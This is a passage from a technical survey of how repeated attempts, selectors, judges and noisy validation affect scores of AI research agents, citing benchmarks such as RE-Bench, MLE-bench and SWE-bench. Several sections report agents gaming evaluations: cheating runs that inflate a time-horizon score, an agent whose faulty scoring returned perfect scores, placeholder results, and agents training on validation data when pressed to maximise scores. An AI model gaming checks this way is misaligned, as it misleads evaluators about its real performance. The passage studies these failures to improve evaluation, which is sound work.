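The threshold had changed over time. In its DeepSeek-V3 report, METR counted a score of 0.8 or more as a success on all its tasks, and admitted that this was too strict for some and too lenient for others. It would have been strict on RE-Bench, where experts averaged 0.64. Success rates from different reports are comparable only if the thresholds match.

A page of test results, Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, collects the success marks from METR's published logs for more than 30 models:

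| Model | Share of single runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.05 |
| o1 | 0.07 |
| o3 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 |

The page doesn't state the threshold. If the threshold in the logs is still the one that Kwa and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the average expert's result from a full day of work in 97% of its attempts. Experts would pass that threshold about half the time, unless their scores are heavily skewed. The zero for DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with its 24th percentile, since even its best of 16 short runs scored below an average expert.

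Repeated attempts can raise Claude Opus 4.6's success rate of 0.97 by at most three percentage points, but they could help a weaker model much more. If GPT-5 had the same 38% chance of success on each of the seven tasks, its pass@8 would be 0.98. A chart of pass@8 would then show the two models as roughly equal, even though GPT-5 fails most of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 fails almost none. GPT-5's pass@8 would be lower if its successes were concentrated on a few tasks.

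With this threshold, RE-Bench can therefore no longer separate the strongest models, and Claude Opus 4.6 already has successors. Graded scores might still distinguish them, since the threshold counts a run that just reaches the human average the same as one that far exceeds the reference solution. Seven tasks are also too few to rank the lower-scoring models reliably. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 0.03, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.09.

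Success rates from METR's logs also depend on how METR treats cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

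### Whether independent repeats use the hours well

A user with 32 hours could let each run build on the results of earlier ones instead of starting every run from scratch. A best-of-k score might then understate what the agent can do in that time.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested this on 30 MLE-bench competitions. Their system runs eight agents in parallel, each with its own GPU. A central program stores every finished solution with its score. When an agent is free, the program hands it an earlier solution to improve, usually one of the better ones, and in 15% of cases two solutions to combine. For comparison, the researchers switched the sharing off. Each agent then started from scratch every time, with no memory of its own previous attempt, and at the end the system chose the best solution by its score on hidden validation data. They also ran the sharing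 version with a single agent on one GPU, which could build only on its own work. The scores are percentiles on the competitions' human leaderboards:

| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs, shared results | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight GPUs, independent attempts | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One GPU, building on its own results | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

The independent attempts improved quickly, then levelled off at about nine hours with a score close to the single GPU's after 72 hours. Between 24 and 72 hours, they gained 1.2 points from 384 additional GPU-hours, while attempts that shared results gained 4.2 points from the same additional compute.

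Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the independent set-up effectively wastes seven of its eight GPUs, which is fair for the hours after the ninth but too harsh for the first nine. Eight GPUs running for nine hours use 72 GPU-hours, the same as one GPU running for 72 hours. The independent attempts had by then produced about the same result as the single GPU did in 72 hours, in an eighth of the calendar time.

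Agents that shared results did better than either a single agent or independent attempts. With 24 GPU-hours in total, eight agents that shared results reached a percentile of 59.9 in three hours, 3.1 points more than the single agent reached in 24. By 144 GPU-hours, the lead had grown to 7.5 points. Each percentile has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the two scores in each comparison are treated as separate samples, only the 10.8-point gap between shared and independent attempts at 72 hours is more than twice its standard error.

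The researchers also fitted a formula to the results with sharing. For N agents working for t hours,

percentile = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

With base-10 logarithms, the formula comes within about two points of the measured scores. For a total of 32 GPU-hours, it gives the 59th percentile for one agent working for 32 hours, the 62nd for two agents working for 16 hours each, the 63rd for four working for eight hours each, and the 62nd for eight working for four hours each. When agents can share, the division hardly matters as long as it avoids the extremes. The formula gives only the 47th percentile for 64 agents working for half an hour each, but that is far outside the range of one to eight agents that the researchers tested.

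### Why another comparison found no difference

Work by Brilliantov and colleagues, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, seems to contradict this. On 29 competitions of the same kind, they gave an agent 24 hours on one GPU, divided into attempts of up to six hours, and varied only what each new attempt started from. One version continued from the most recent solution, and another from the solution with the best validation score. A third balanced choosing solutions with good scores against choosing ones the agent had explored less. In the fourth, every attempt was independent.

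The independent attempts had the lowest average, but no two versions differed by a statistically significant amount. The largest gap was 2.7 percentile points in favour of the version that weighed scores against exploration (95% interval from 1.4 points against it to 6.6 points in its favour).

The size of the budget explains much of the disagreement. The Apple and EPFL agents had 24 GPU-hours per task, which the eight GPUs in the *AIRA2* experiment used in three hours. At that point sharing was ahead by 5.2 points, which is within the Apple and EPFL team's interval. The 10.8-point gap appeared only after 576 GPU-hours. Brilliantov and colleagues also saw their independent attempts start strongly and then slow down, and suspected a ceiling that an agent can pass only by refining earlier work. A longer experiment might have shown the same gap.

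The length of each attempt probably matters too. An agent that works for up to six hours can inspect the data, test ideas with little compute and correct its mistakes before its one full training run. It can then get much of the benefit of building on earlier results within a single attempt, which leaves less for an outside program to add.

A further experiment by the same team supports this explanation. They let one session run for the full 24 hours and left all decisions to the agent. It beat the independent attempts by 5.1 percentile points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.0, and its medal rate was 12 percentage points higher. The best solutions in both sets were almost equally good, so the advantage came mainly from picking the right one (see the next section). Results also depended on the model. The long session was 4.5 points ahead with Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model, but 4.0 points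 behind with the much smaller Gemma 4 31B. The researchers suggest that weaker models may use the freedom less well, or may lose important details when a long session exceeds their memory.

Sharing between agents can also worsen results. In another test, on 14 harder competitions, Brilliantov and colleagues ran three long sessions side by side on one machine. The selected result fell from the 68th percentile when the agents had no contact to the 59th when they could message each other. The agents in *AIRA2* did not send messages, but exchanged finished solutions and their measured scores through a central program. This difference may explain why sharing helped in *AIRA2* and not in the other system, but no experiment has yet compared the two methods directly.

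The type of task also matters. Zou and colleagues compared six research agents on their 18 tasks, all using GPT-5.4 and 100 experiments per run. The simplest agent keeps a change to the code only if it improves the validation score. Its average improvement was 0.192 on a normalised scale, almost the same as the 0.193 of an elaborate system that searches a tree of alternatives. The simple method did best on tasks where small changes often helped, and tended to get stuck where most changes failed. Methods that pursued several lines of work at once did better on those harder tasks. An agent that started with the simple method and branched out when progress stopped did better than all six.

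One of the two agents with the lowest averages develops a batch of ideas separately and carries nothing over between them, so it is the closest of the six to making independent attempts. The other uses a sophisticated tree search, so sharing information between attempts does not guarantee a good result.

Independent repeats are a sensible way to use the first part of a time budget, especially when many machines are available and time is short. Once new attempts stop beating the best old one, the remaining hours are better spent improving existing work. On RE-Bench, a best-of-64 score may therefore understate what an agent could achieve in 32 hours if it kept its best work and continued from there. Similarly, the best of four separate one-day attempts may understate what one expert could achieve in four consecutive days.

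## Picking one attempt when the true score is hidden

Agents on RE-Bench could look up their own scores, so they could identify their best attempt. But most research tasks use hidden data for the final score, so the attempt has to be chosen by a method that can miss the best one.

The selection gap, which is the oracle's score minus the selected score, measures what an imperfect choice costs. In the invented image task, with runs scoring 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.1, a validation score that points to the 0.6 run leaves a gap of 0.5. The share of the gain recovered compares the selector with a random pick:

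share recovered = (selected score − single-run score) / (oracle's score − single-run score)

In the example, the share is (0.6 − 0.38) / (1.1 − 0.38), or 31%. Picking at random recovers 0% on average, and an oracle recovers 100%. The share is negative if the selector tends to pick worse attempts. It is unstable when the oracle gains little over a single run, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

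### A software case with a high share

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, eight times on each of 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Agents in this benchmark repair faults in real software, and their repairs are checked with hidden tests. A single run solved 67.0% of the tasks, and 79.0% were solved by at least one of the eight runs. The researchers' selector, which never saw the hidden tests, picked a working repair for 76.4% of the tasks. This was 9.4 points better than a single run, or 78% of the 12.0 points an oracle would have gained, and left a selection gap of 2.6 points.

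The selector first uses a language model critic, which reads each repair separately and accepts or rejects it. A model then compares the accepted repairs in pairs, and the selector submits the repair that wins the most comparisons.

The single-run figure comes from runs other than the eight in the pool, but this makes little difference. The share would be 80% if the eight runs had averaged 66%, and 76% if they had averaged 68%.

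Better selection could not have added much here. On 89% of the tasks the system failed, none of the eight runs contained a working repair. The selector passed over a working repair on only the other 11%. More runs would not have helped much either, since going from eight to sixteen raised the oracle's score by just 0.2 points.

### Validation scores in machine learning

On a machine learning task, the obvious selector is the validation score. It costs nothing extra and usually has the same units as the hidden test score. Brilliantov and colleagues used this selector in the competition experiments described in the previous section. The scores below are percentiles on the human leaderboards of 29 competitions, after 24 hours with the open-weight model GLM 5.2:

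| How the agent used its 24 hours | Selected | Oracle | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.2) |
| Each attempt continues from the latest | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4 to 2.9) |
| Each attempt continues from the best so far | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| Attempts balance good scores and exploration | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5 to 5.4) |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3 to 9.6) |

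Independent attempts match one long session by the oracle's score but come last by the selected score.

The average single attempt in this set-up reached the 55.2nd percentile. Picking by validation score therefore gained 9.1 of the 15.9 points available from independent attempts, or 57%. If the 15.9 points are treated as exact, the interval for the gap puts this share between 39% and 73%.

Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that the validation scores of independent attempts are not comparable. In each attempt, the agent chooses which part of the training data to hold back for validation. Suppose it holds back easy examples in one attempt and measures 90% accuracy, then holds back hard ones in another and measures 85%. If the true accuracies are 80% and 84%, choosing by validation score selects the worse model. Within one long session, the agent normally reuses the same validation data, so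 an error in the level of the scores affects all its solutions alike and doesn't change their ranking.

The table fits this explanation, since the gap is largest where attempts share nothing, but the researchers did not test it directly. If they are right, the gap should grow with the number of different validation methods in the pool, not just with the number of solutions. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also favours scores that are high by chance, an effect the next section covers.

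### Three sessions instead of one

The gap also widened when the team ran three parallel sessions on 14 harder competitions. The selected score rose from 66.5 (95% interval 62.5 to 70.0) with one session to 67.8 (64.6 to 70.6) with three, while the oracle's score with three reached 71.8. If 66.5 is used as the single-run score, the selector gained 1.3 points, about 24% of the oracle's 5.3-point gain.

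That percentage is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the change in the selected score runs from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 6.1, which is wider than the entire gain an oracle could achieve. Although the selected score rose, the share of competitions in which the selected solution earned a medal fell from 55.7% with one session to 52.4% with three.

A 12-hour repeat, in which the agents also received reminders of the time, had a similar result. The oracle's score rose from 63.2 with one session to 70.4 with three, while the selected score rose from 58.8 to 59.8. The share recovered was about 8%, and its interval again included a loss.

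Short independent attempts probably have a higher share because many of them are poor, and a validation score can easily weed those out. In a long session, the agent discards its own failures before it submits anything, so the selector has to choose among three good solutions, which is harder.

Letting the three sessions message each other lowered the selected score by 8.9 points but the oracle's score by only 3.2, so it harmed selection more than it harmed the work itself.

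### When the selector changes the ranking

The way an attempt is selected can also change which agent looks better. Brilliantov and colleagues tested several published research systems with GLM 5.2 on 30 competitions, including MLEvolve, which searches a tree of candidate programs, and AiScientist, in which one agent directs the work and chooses what to submit. If an oracle picked each system's best attempt, MLEvolve would lead by 64.9 to 62.4. When the attempts actually selected are scored, AiScientist leads by 61.4 to 54.3.

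MLEvolve has a language model read the validation score from each program's printed output and keeps the program with the best score. In AiScientist, the agent must compare its candidates before it submits, and where it recorded its reasons, it had used a validation procedure it designed itself. AiScientist's selection gap was 1.0 point and MLEvolve's was 10.6. Choosing between the two systems by oracle score would favor MLEvolve, even though AiScientist delivers better results.

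### What it costs to narrow the gap

If incomparable validation scores cause the gap, making attempts validate in the same way should reduce it. Brilliantov and colleagues tried three changes to independent attempts, with a budget of 12 hours:

| Set-up | Selected | Oracle | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict instructions on validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
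| Common starting solution | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| Validation answers hidden from the agent | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |

In the third set-up, one short attempt first built a simple solution with a carefully designed validation method, and all later attempts started from its files. This cut the gap by more than half, but it also lowered the oracle's score by 4.7 points, and the selected score did not improve. The oracle's score plausibly fell because attempts with a common starting point explore fewer approaches.

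In the last set-up, the harness held back part of the training data and hid the answers from the agent, which left the agent less data to train on. Users could not normally do this, because it relied on the benchmark's own scripts for splitting the data. The researchers included the set-up to see the most such a split could achieve, and it still did no better than leaving the agents alone.

Strict instructions had the highest selected score, but the intervals for all four selected scores overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that any of the changes helps. It does show why a small selection gap is not a goal in itself. An agent that submits its only attempt has a gap of zero, however low its score. Users care about the selected score, and the gap only helps to explain it.

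### Tests and the limit set by false positives

An attempt passes or fails a test. Tests can check things that a validation score misses, such as whether a faster program still gives correct results. Their weakness is false positives, which are wrong answers that pass.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and a test passes every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the 10 right answers pass, and so do nine of the 90 wrong ones. Only 10 of the 19 accepted answers, or 53%, are right, and the test result doesn't distinguish them from the other nine. Further attempts add right and wrong answers to the accepted set in the same proportion.

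More generally, let p be the agent's success rate, t the share of right answers that pass and f the share of wrong answers that pass. An attempt is right and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that if the selector picks at random among the accepted answers of N independent attempts, then

probability of submitting a right answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

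The second factor is the probability that the test accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The limit is therefore a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. Submitting the first accepted answer gives the same result. With the numbers above, the outcomes are:

| Attempts | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing accepted | At least one attempt is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
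| 1 | 10% | 9% | 81% | 10% |
| 5 | 34% | 31% | 35% | 41% |
| 10 | 46% | 42% | 12% | 65% |
| 20 | 52% | 47% | 1% | 88% |
| 50 | 53% | 47% | 0% | 99% |

The last column is pass@k. At 50 attempts, the user gets a wrong answer nearly half the time, even though pass@k suggests that the agent almost never fails.

A stricter test that passes only 1% of wrong answers would raise the limit to 92%, the share of accepted answers that would be right. Doubling the agent's success rate to 20% while keeping the original test would raise the limit only to 71%.

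Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that no number of attempts can overcome this limit, and measured it on short programming problems. They used a benchmark's original tests to select answers and a much larger set of tests to check whether those answers were right. Among answers that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some models, the share of accepted answers that were right was lower than the single-attempt success rate of GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, so they could not have matched one GPT-4o attempt with any number of their own.

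Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite result for the same kind of problem. Only 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. The two findings can both hold because weak models produce many more wrong answers. If a test accepted every right answer and passed wrong ones at these rates, wrong answers would make up 12% of the accepted answers from a weak model that succeeds 10% of the time, and 3% of those from a strong model that succeeds 90% of the time. But strong models' mistakes are harder to catch, so an evaluator who changes the agent should measure the test's error rate again.

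False positives matter more when a wrong answer does harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right answer a value of 1 and each accepted wrong answer a penalty, then looked for the number of attempts with the highest total. It was often below ten, even with no penalty for extra attempts, and sometimes it was zero. In the example above, the test accepts nine wrong answers for every ten right ones, so if the penalty is 2, making any attempts gives a negative total. The best number can fall between zero and unlimited because tasks differ in difficulty. Early attempts produce accepted answers for the easy tasks, so later ones go to hard tasks, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

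Rejecting right answers, the opposite error, does more harm when an agent has few attempts than when it has many. Iyengar examined an agent that solved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one run. Submitting only repairs that a language model rated above a fixed threshold lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some good repairs and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. The best policy was no threshold for one run, a lenient one for two runs and a stricter one for four or more.

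Tests can also be too easy to distinguish between good attempts. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, Voboril and Szeider (2026) had agents rewrite mathematical descriptions of planning problems so that a solver would find better solutions in a fixed time. Each agent produced several versions, tried them on three small examples and chose one. The correctness check worked very well, and no chosen version gave an invalid solution in 1,500 later comparisons. The performance check was less informative. In a comparison on four problems, the versions chosen by each of four language models beat the original on all 12 small examples, but on 40 new ones they beat it 38, 35, 32 and 31 times.

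### Judges that cannot separate close candidates

Without tests or comparable validation scores, a user can ask a language model to grade each attempt. This judge can read the code, the logs and the agent's write-up. Users often check a judge by measuring how well its grades correlate with true quality over a large collection of answers, but this correlation can be misleading.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. An oracle picks the 0.90 candidate. If the judge gives all four the same grade, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74, so the judge recovers none of the oracle's gain over random choice. The same judge may correctly give low grades to four bad answers to another question. Its grades then correlate well with quality across both questions,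 but only because they separate the good set of answers from the bad one. To decide which answer to submit, the user needs grades that separate answers to the same question.

Landesberg had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 questions from users of a chatbot comparison site. The correlation between grades and reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Selecting the answer with the highest grade achieved 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice (95% interval 19% to 23%). GPT-5 picked the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. One reason it did not do better was that it used only about 20 different grades on a scale from 0 to 100, so two answers to the same question received the same grade 67% of the time.

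Research attempts are often just as close in score. A judge that reads two scripts from the flight-delay task would typically have to predict a difference of about 0.015 AUC without training either model. Even an imperfect validation score measures something directly related to that difference.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to mathematics problems. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the eight models judged them correct. A majority vote of nine judge calls accepted slightly more right answers than a single call did, but also slightly more wrong ones, and final success changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. On difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls raised success by 1.2 points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

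A selector that does well on one kind of task can also fail on another. In the same data, a score that combined many judges and scoring models picked a right answer for 86–93% of the mathematics problems, compared with roughly 81% for majority votes of judges. On the science questions it picked a right answer for about 43%, less than a single judge call did. An evaluator can check for this beforehand by trying the selector on a few tasks with known true scores and calculating the share recovered on each task.

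### Comparing attempts in pairs

Asking a judge which of two attempts is better, instead of having it grade each one separately, removes most ties. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers. Separate grades tied on 60% of the pairs and recovered 21% of the possible gain, while direct comparison tied on 4% and recovered 61%. When the grades tied but one answer was better, the judge usually chose correctly in the direct comparison, so its grades were too coarse to show differences it could detect.

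The 61% somewhat overstates how well comparison works, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Choosing between two candidates is also easier than choosing among four, and in stricter tests with four, comparison did not always beat grading.

The advantage of comparison grows with the number of attempts. On school-level mathematics problems, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that comparisons recovered 77–80% of the gain with two, four or eight candidates. Critics that assessed each candidate separately recovered less as candidates were added, because the share of problems with a tie for the top score rose from 56% to 93%. Eight candidates make 28 pairs, but comparing them can still be inexpensive. In the software case, selection with one vote per pair solved 75.5% of the tasks at $0.97 per task, and three votes per pair solved 76.2% at $1.10.

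Asking a weak judge to compare the same two attempts many times and taking the majority vote helps less in practice than in theory. If a judge prefers the better attempt 59% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of about 80 votes is right 95% of the time. But repeated votes from one model are not independent, because it reads the same evidence each time. An average of 59% may also include pairs on which the judge is nearly always wrong, and for those pairs, more votes make a wrong majority more likely.

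Giving the judge better evidence helps more than adding votes. In another experiment, Sunkaraneni and colleagues used a fixed set of repairs by the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B and let the judge look at the surrounding software as well as the repairs. The judge's accuracy on pairs of one working and one faulty repair rose from 54% to 59%, counting ties as half right. It recovered 40% of the gain, up from 24%, but each judgement took much longer. For a research task, the equivalent would be to let the judge run the code and evaluate every attempt on the same validation data.

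The 78% from the main software experiment is therefore not typical of software, let alone other fields. In some of the team's other tests, a simple rule beat the judge, and in one, the judge's choices were worse than no selection.

### Trained verifiers

A verifier is a model trained specifically to judge attempts. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a small verifier with 4 billion parameters, trained on records of agent runs in which people had marked each step as correct or incorrect. Scout reads the whole record of a run and estimates the probability that the run succeeded. The selector then keeps the run with the highest estimate.

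Scout chose one of five runs for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and its choices solved 90.2% of the tasks, compared with 81.8% for a single run of Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger general-purpose model, reached 84.3% when choosing among the same runs. Gemini 3.0 Flash reached 80.9%, which is no better than a single run.

The gain on SWE-bench Verified was smaller. Scout's selection solved 78.0% of the tasks, compared with 75.6% for a single run of Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.8% for one of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scout's training data included runs on these two benchmarks, mostly Terminal-Bench, which may explain part of its success on them. On BixBench, a set of biological data analyses that was not in its training data, selection raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%. Trained verifiers look promising for research tasks that resemble their training data, but in a new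 field, a gain of three points is a more realistic expectation than eight.

General-purpose judges have biases that training can reduce. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but 39% of the runs it flagged were sound. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but caught only 32% of the failures. A constant bias matters when the judge's verdict decides whether to submit anything, but not when the judge only ranks attempts, since it affects all of them equally.

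### Human readers

A person who reads the code and the log can notice that test data leaked into training, or that the agent entered a placeholder result instead of computing one. But like any other selector, a person cannot see the hidden score, and two sound scripts whose models differ by one point of accuracy look much the same.

The runs that Rahman and colleagues collected suggest that the logs need careful reading. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct, so someone who checks only the end of the log will miss most failures. The runs averaged about 30 steps and went up to 200, and reading several in full takes time from a skilled reader. A later section covers whether the benefit justifies that time.

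Even careful readers disagree about whether a run contains a mistake. Two people in the study independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and their agreement on whether there was one had a kappa of 0.77 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A third person settled the disputes. The readers judged each run separately and were not asked to pick the best of several, which would also require ranking runs that contain no mistake.

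## When noise, overfitting or cheating picks the winner

The attempt with the highest measured score is usually both better and luckier than average, so its score tends to overstate its quality. This effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Faulty scoring code and cheating also inflate the maximum score, often by much more.

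### How a maximum selects errors

Suppose the true quality of an agent's attempts varies with standard deviation σ, and each measurement adds an independent error with standard deviation τ. Both follow normal distributions with mean 0. The evaluator sees only the sum of the two and picks the attempt with the highest sum. With m(k) again standing for the expected highest of k standard normal draws, the averages are

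reported score of the winner = m(k) × √(σ² + τ²)

quality of the truly best attempt = m(k) × σ

true quality of the winner = m(k) × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

The last formula holds because true quality accounts, on average, for a share σ² / (σ² + τ²) of a measured score's distance from the mean. When σ and τ are both 1, that share is one half:

| Attempts | Reported score of the winner | Truly best attempt | True quality of the winner |
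|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 2.34 | 1.66 |

With eight attempts, the evaluator picks one that it scores at 2.01 but whose true score is 1.01, and passes over one whose true score is 1.42. More attempts still lead to a better choice, but they also widen the gap between the chosen attempt's reported and true scores.

The share of the gain recovered is the winner's true quality divided by the best attempt's. For any number of attempts, it equals σ / √(σ² + τ²), which is 71% here and is also the correlation between measured and true scores. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge roughly fits this rule, with a correlation of 0.27 and a recovered share of 21%.

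Only errors that differ between attempts count towards τ. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and each attempt is scored on its own set of 1,000 validation examples. The score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the attempts truly differ by about one point, choosing by this score recovers 62% of the gain. With 10,000 examples, the standard error falls to 0.4 points and the share recovered rises to 93%.

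### Scoring the winner again

Measuring the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it corrects an inflated score. The new error is as likely to be negative as positive, so the new score averages 1.01 in the example with eight attempts.

Rescoring the winner corrects the reported score but doesn't improve the choice of winner. To improve the choice, the evaluator can rescore all eight attempts and rank them by the average of their two scores. This halves the variance of the error and raises the winner's true quality from 1.01 to 1.16. The evaluator then needs to score the winner a third time for the report, because choosing the attempt with the highest average biases that average upward. Rescoring a few finalists and publishing the highest of their new scores would bring part of the bias back.

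### What noisy selection costs research agents

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on 22 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. Their agents spent 24 hours on each competition, writing many candidate programs and improving the promising ones. Each candidate output its own validation score, averaged over five splits of the training data, and the system submitted the candidate with the highest score.

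When the researchers chose the final candidate by its test score instead, the share of runs that won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. Without choosing by test score, they report medal rates of about 40% to 47% for the same model.

The researchers also let the test score guide the whole search. For the two methods that explored widely, this worked no better than using the test score only for the final choice. For the two greedy methods, which always build on the current best candidate, the final choice accounted for more than 60% of the difference. The searches had mostly found better solutions than the ones submitted.

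The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what a better selector could gain. Test sets are finite, so the highest test score among the candidates is partly due to luck. The same caution applies to the selection gaps in the previous section, which also treat the hidden test score as the candidate's true performance.

Much of the loss came from choosing wrongly among top candidates with similar validation scores. Taking the best test score among the three candidates with the highest validation scores gained about 10 points. A user could get some of this benefit by comparing those three candidates on fresh data.

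Toledo and colleagues also tracked one of the greedy systems over the 24 hours. The medal rate estimated from its validation scores kept rising, but its actual medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. The team suspected overfitting, meaning that the search was adapting to peculiarities of the validation data that don't carry over to new data.

### Scoring that agents cannot influence

Many of the same researchers later built *AIRA2*, the system of agents that share solutions through a central program, and changed how it scores them. Before a search begins, Hambardzumyan and colleagues divide the labelled data at random into three parts:

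- Agents train their models on 80% of the data and can see its labels.
- The central program uses 10% to score each finished solution during the search. It runs the solution in a separate copy of the working environment and gives the agents only the score.
- The program uses the last 10% once, after the search, to choose the final solution.

Every solution in every run faces the same division. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version in which agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. The results are percentiles on the human leaderboards of 30 competitions:

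| Scoring | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden and external | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Reported by the agents | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Each percentile has a standard error of 3.4 to 4.3 points. External scoring was ahead by 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, about three times the standard error of such a difference. These gains come from the paper's table, and its text gives slightly smaller ones of 13.0 and 18.4 points. The protected version scored higher even though it never trained on a fifth of the labelled data. Its final choice scored about 4 points below the oracle's at 24 hours, and the gap was slightly smaller at 72 hours.

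The lead was already 16.5 points after three hours, so most of the harm from unreliable scores came early. With self-reported scores, results barely changed between 24 and 72 hours. The percentile fell by half a point, and the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%.

A single bad score can derail a search. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, an agent stored the correct outcomes as text but told the scoring function to expect numbers. The function then returned an error of zero, a perfect score, for any predictions. A search that relies on this score keeps the faulty solution as its best, because nothing can beat it. The noise model uses a normal distribution, which makes no allowance for mistakes this large, so it understates how much they can distort a maximum.

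Brilliantov and colleagues, by contrast, gained nothing from hiding the validation answers, but their agents compared their own solutions before submitting and had a fairly small selection gap to close. External scoring probably helps most in systems like MLEvolve, where a program chooses solutions by their self-reported scores and the gap is wider.

### Noise or memorisation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise, rather than agents memorising their validation data, caused the decline in the earlier work. Under the new protocol, test results kept improving, and it made little difference whether the researchers made the final choice using the 10% of the data that guided the search or the untouched 10%. If the agents had adapted to peculiarities of the 10% that guided the search, solutions chosen on it would have done worse on the test data as time went on, and the untouched 10%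 would have led to clearly better choices.

This is good evidence about the new system but weaker evidence about the old one, because the protocol made scores consistent and hid the validation labels at the same time. Agents can hardly memorise labels they can't see, so the experiment doesn't rule out memorisation by agents that could see them.

The disagreement is partly about what "overfitting" means. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes Cawley and Talbot's 2010 finding that optimising a noisy validation score is itself a cause of overfitting. The resulting error can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms. In that sense, choosing a solution with a lucky score is overfitting even if no model has memorised an answer.

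Bertran and colleagues tested the two conditions separately. They gave agents running on Claude Opus eight machine learning tasks, including image classification and language modelling, with validation sets of at least 5,000 examples. In the ordinary condition, an agent made as many as several hundred changes to its code and saw only the validation score of each model. Validation scores stayed close to scores on hidden data throughout, on all eight tasks.

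The researchers then checked whether the improvements depended on details of the validation data. Each time the agent set a new record, a language model summarised its method in at most 32 tokens, which is enough for a model type and a few settings but not for the answers to thousands of validation examples. A fresh agent received this summary and the training data, but not the validation data or the earlier code. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it.

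In a second condition, agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. For several tasks, the researchers also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels, which rewards memorisation. Of 102 records set under these conditions, 38 were more than 10% better on the validation data than on hidden data. The agent had often trained its model on validation examples.

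These results support the noise explanation for systems that return only a score from fixed data. They also show that memorisation is a danger when agents have the validation labels and are under strong pressure to raise the score. The agents studied by Toledo and colleagues fall between these cases, because they had access to the labels but no instructions pressing them to raise the score. Noise is therefore more likely than memorisation to be the main cause of their losses, but this has not been proven.

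The summary test can also be used to check a winning attempt. In the second condition, fresh agents given summaries of up to 128 tokens matched none of the 38 overfitted results and 58 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce a result is therefore a strong warning sign, at least for exploitation as blatant as in this experiment.

Limited feedback also allows a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an evaluator scores k finished models once each on n validation examples that none of them has used. With 95% confidence, every measured accuracy, including the winner's, is within

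√( ln(40k) / 2n )

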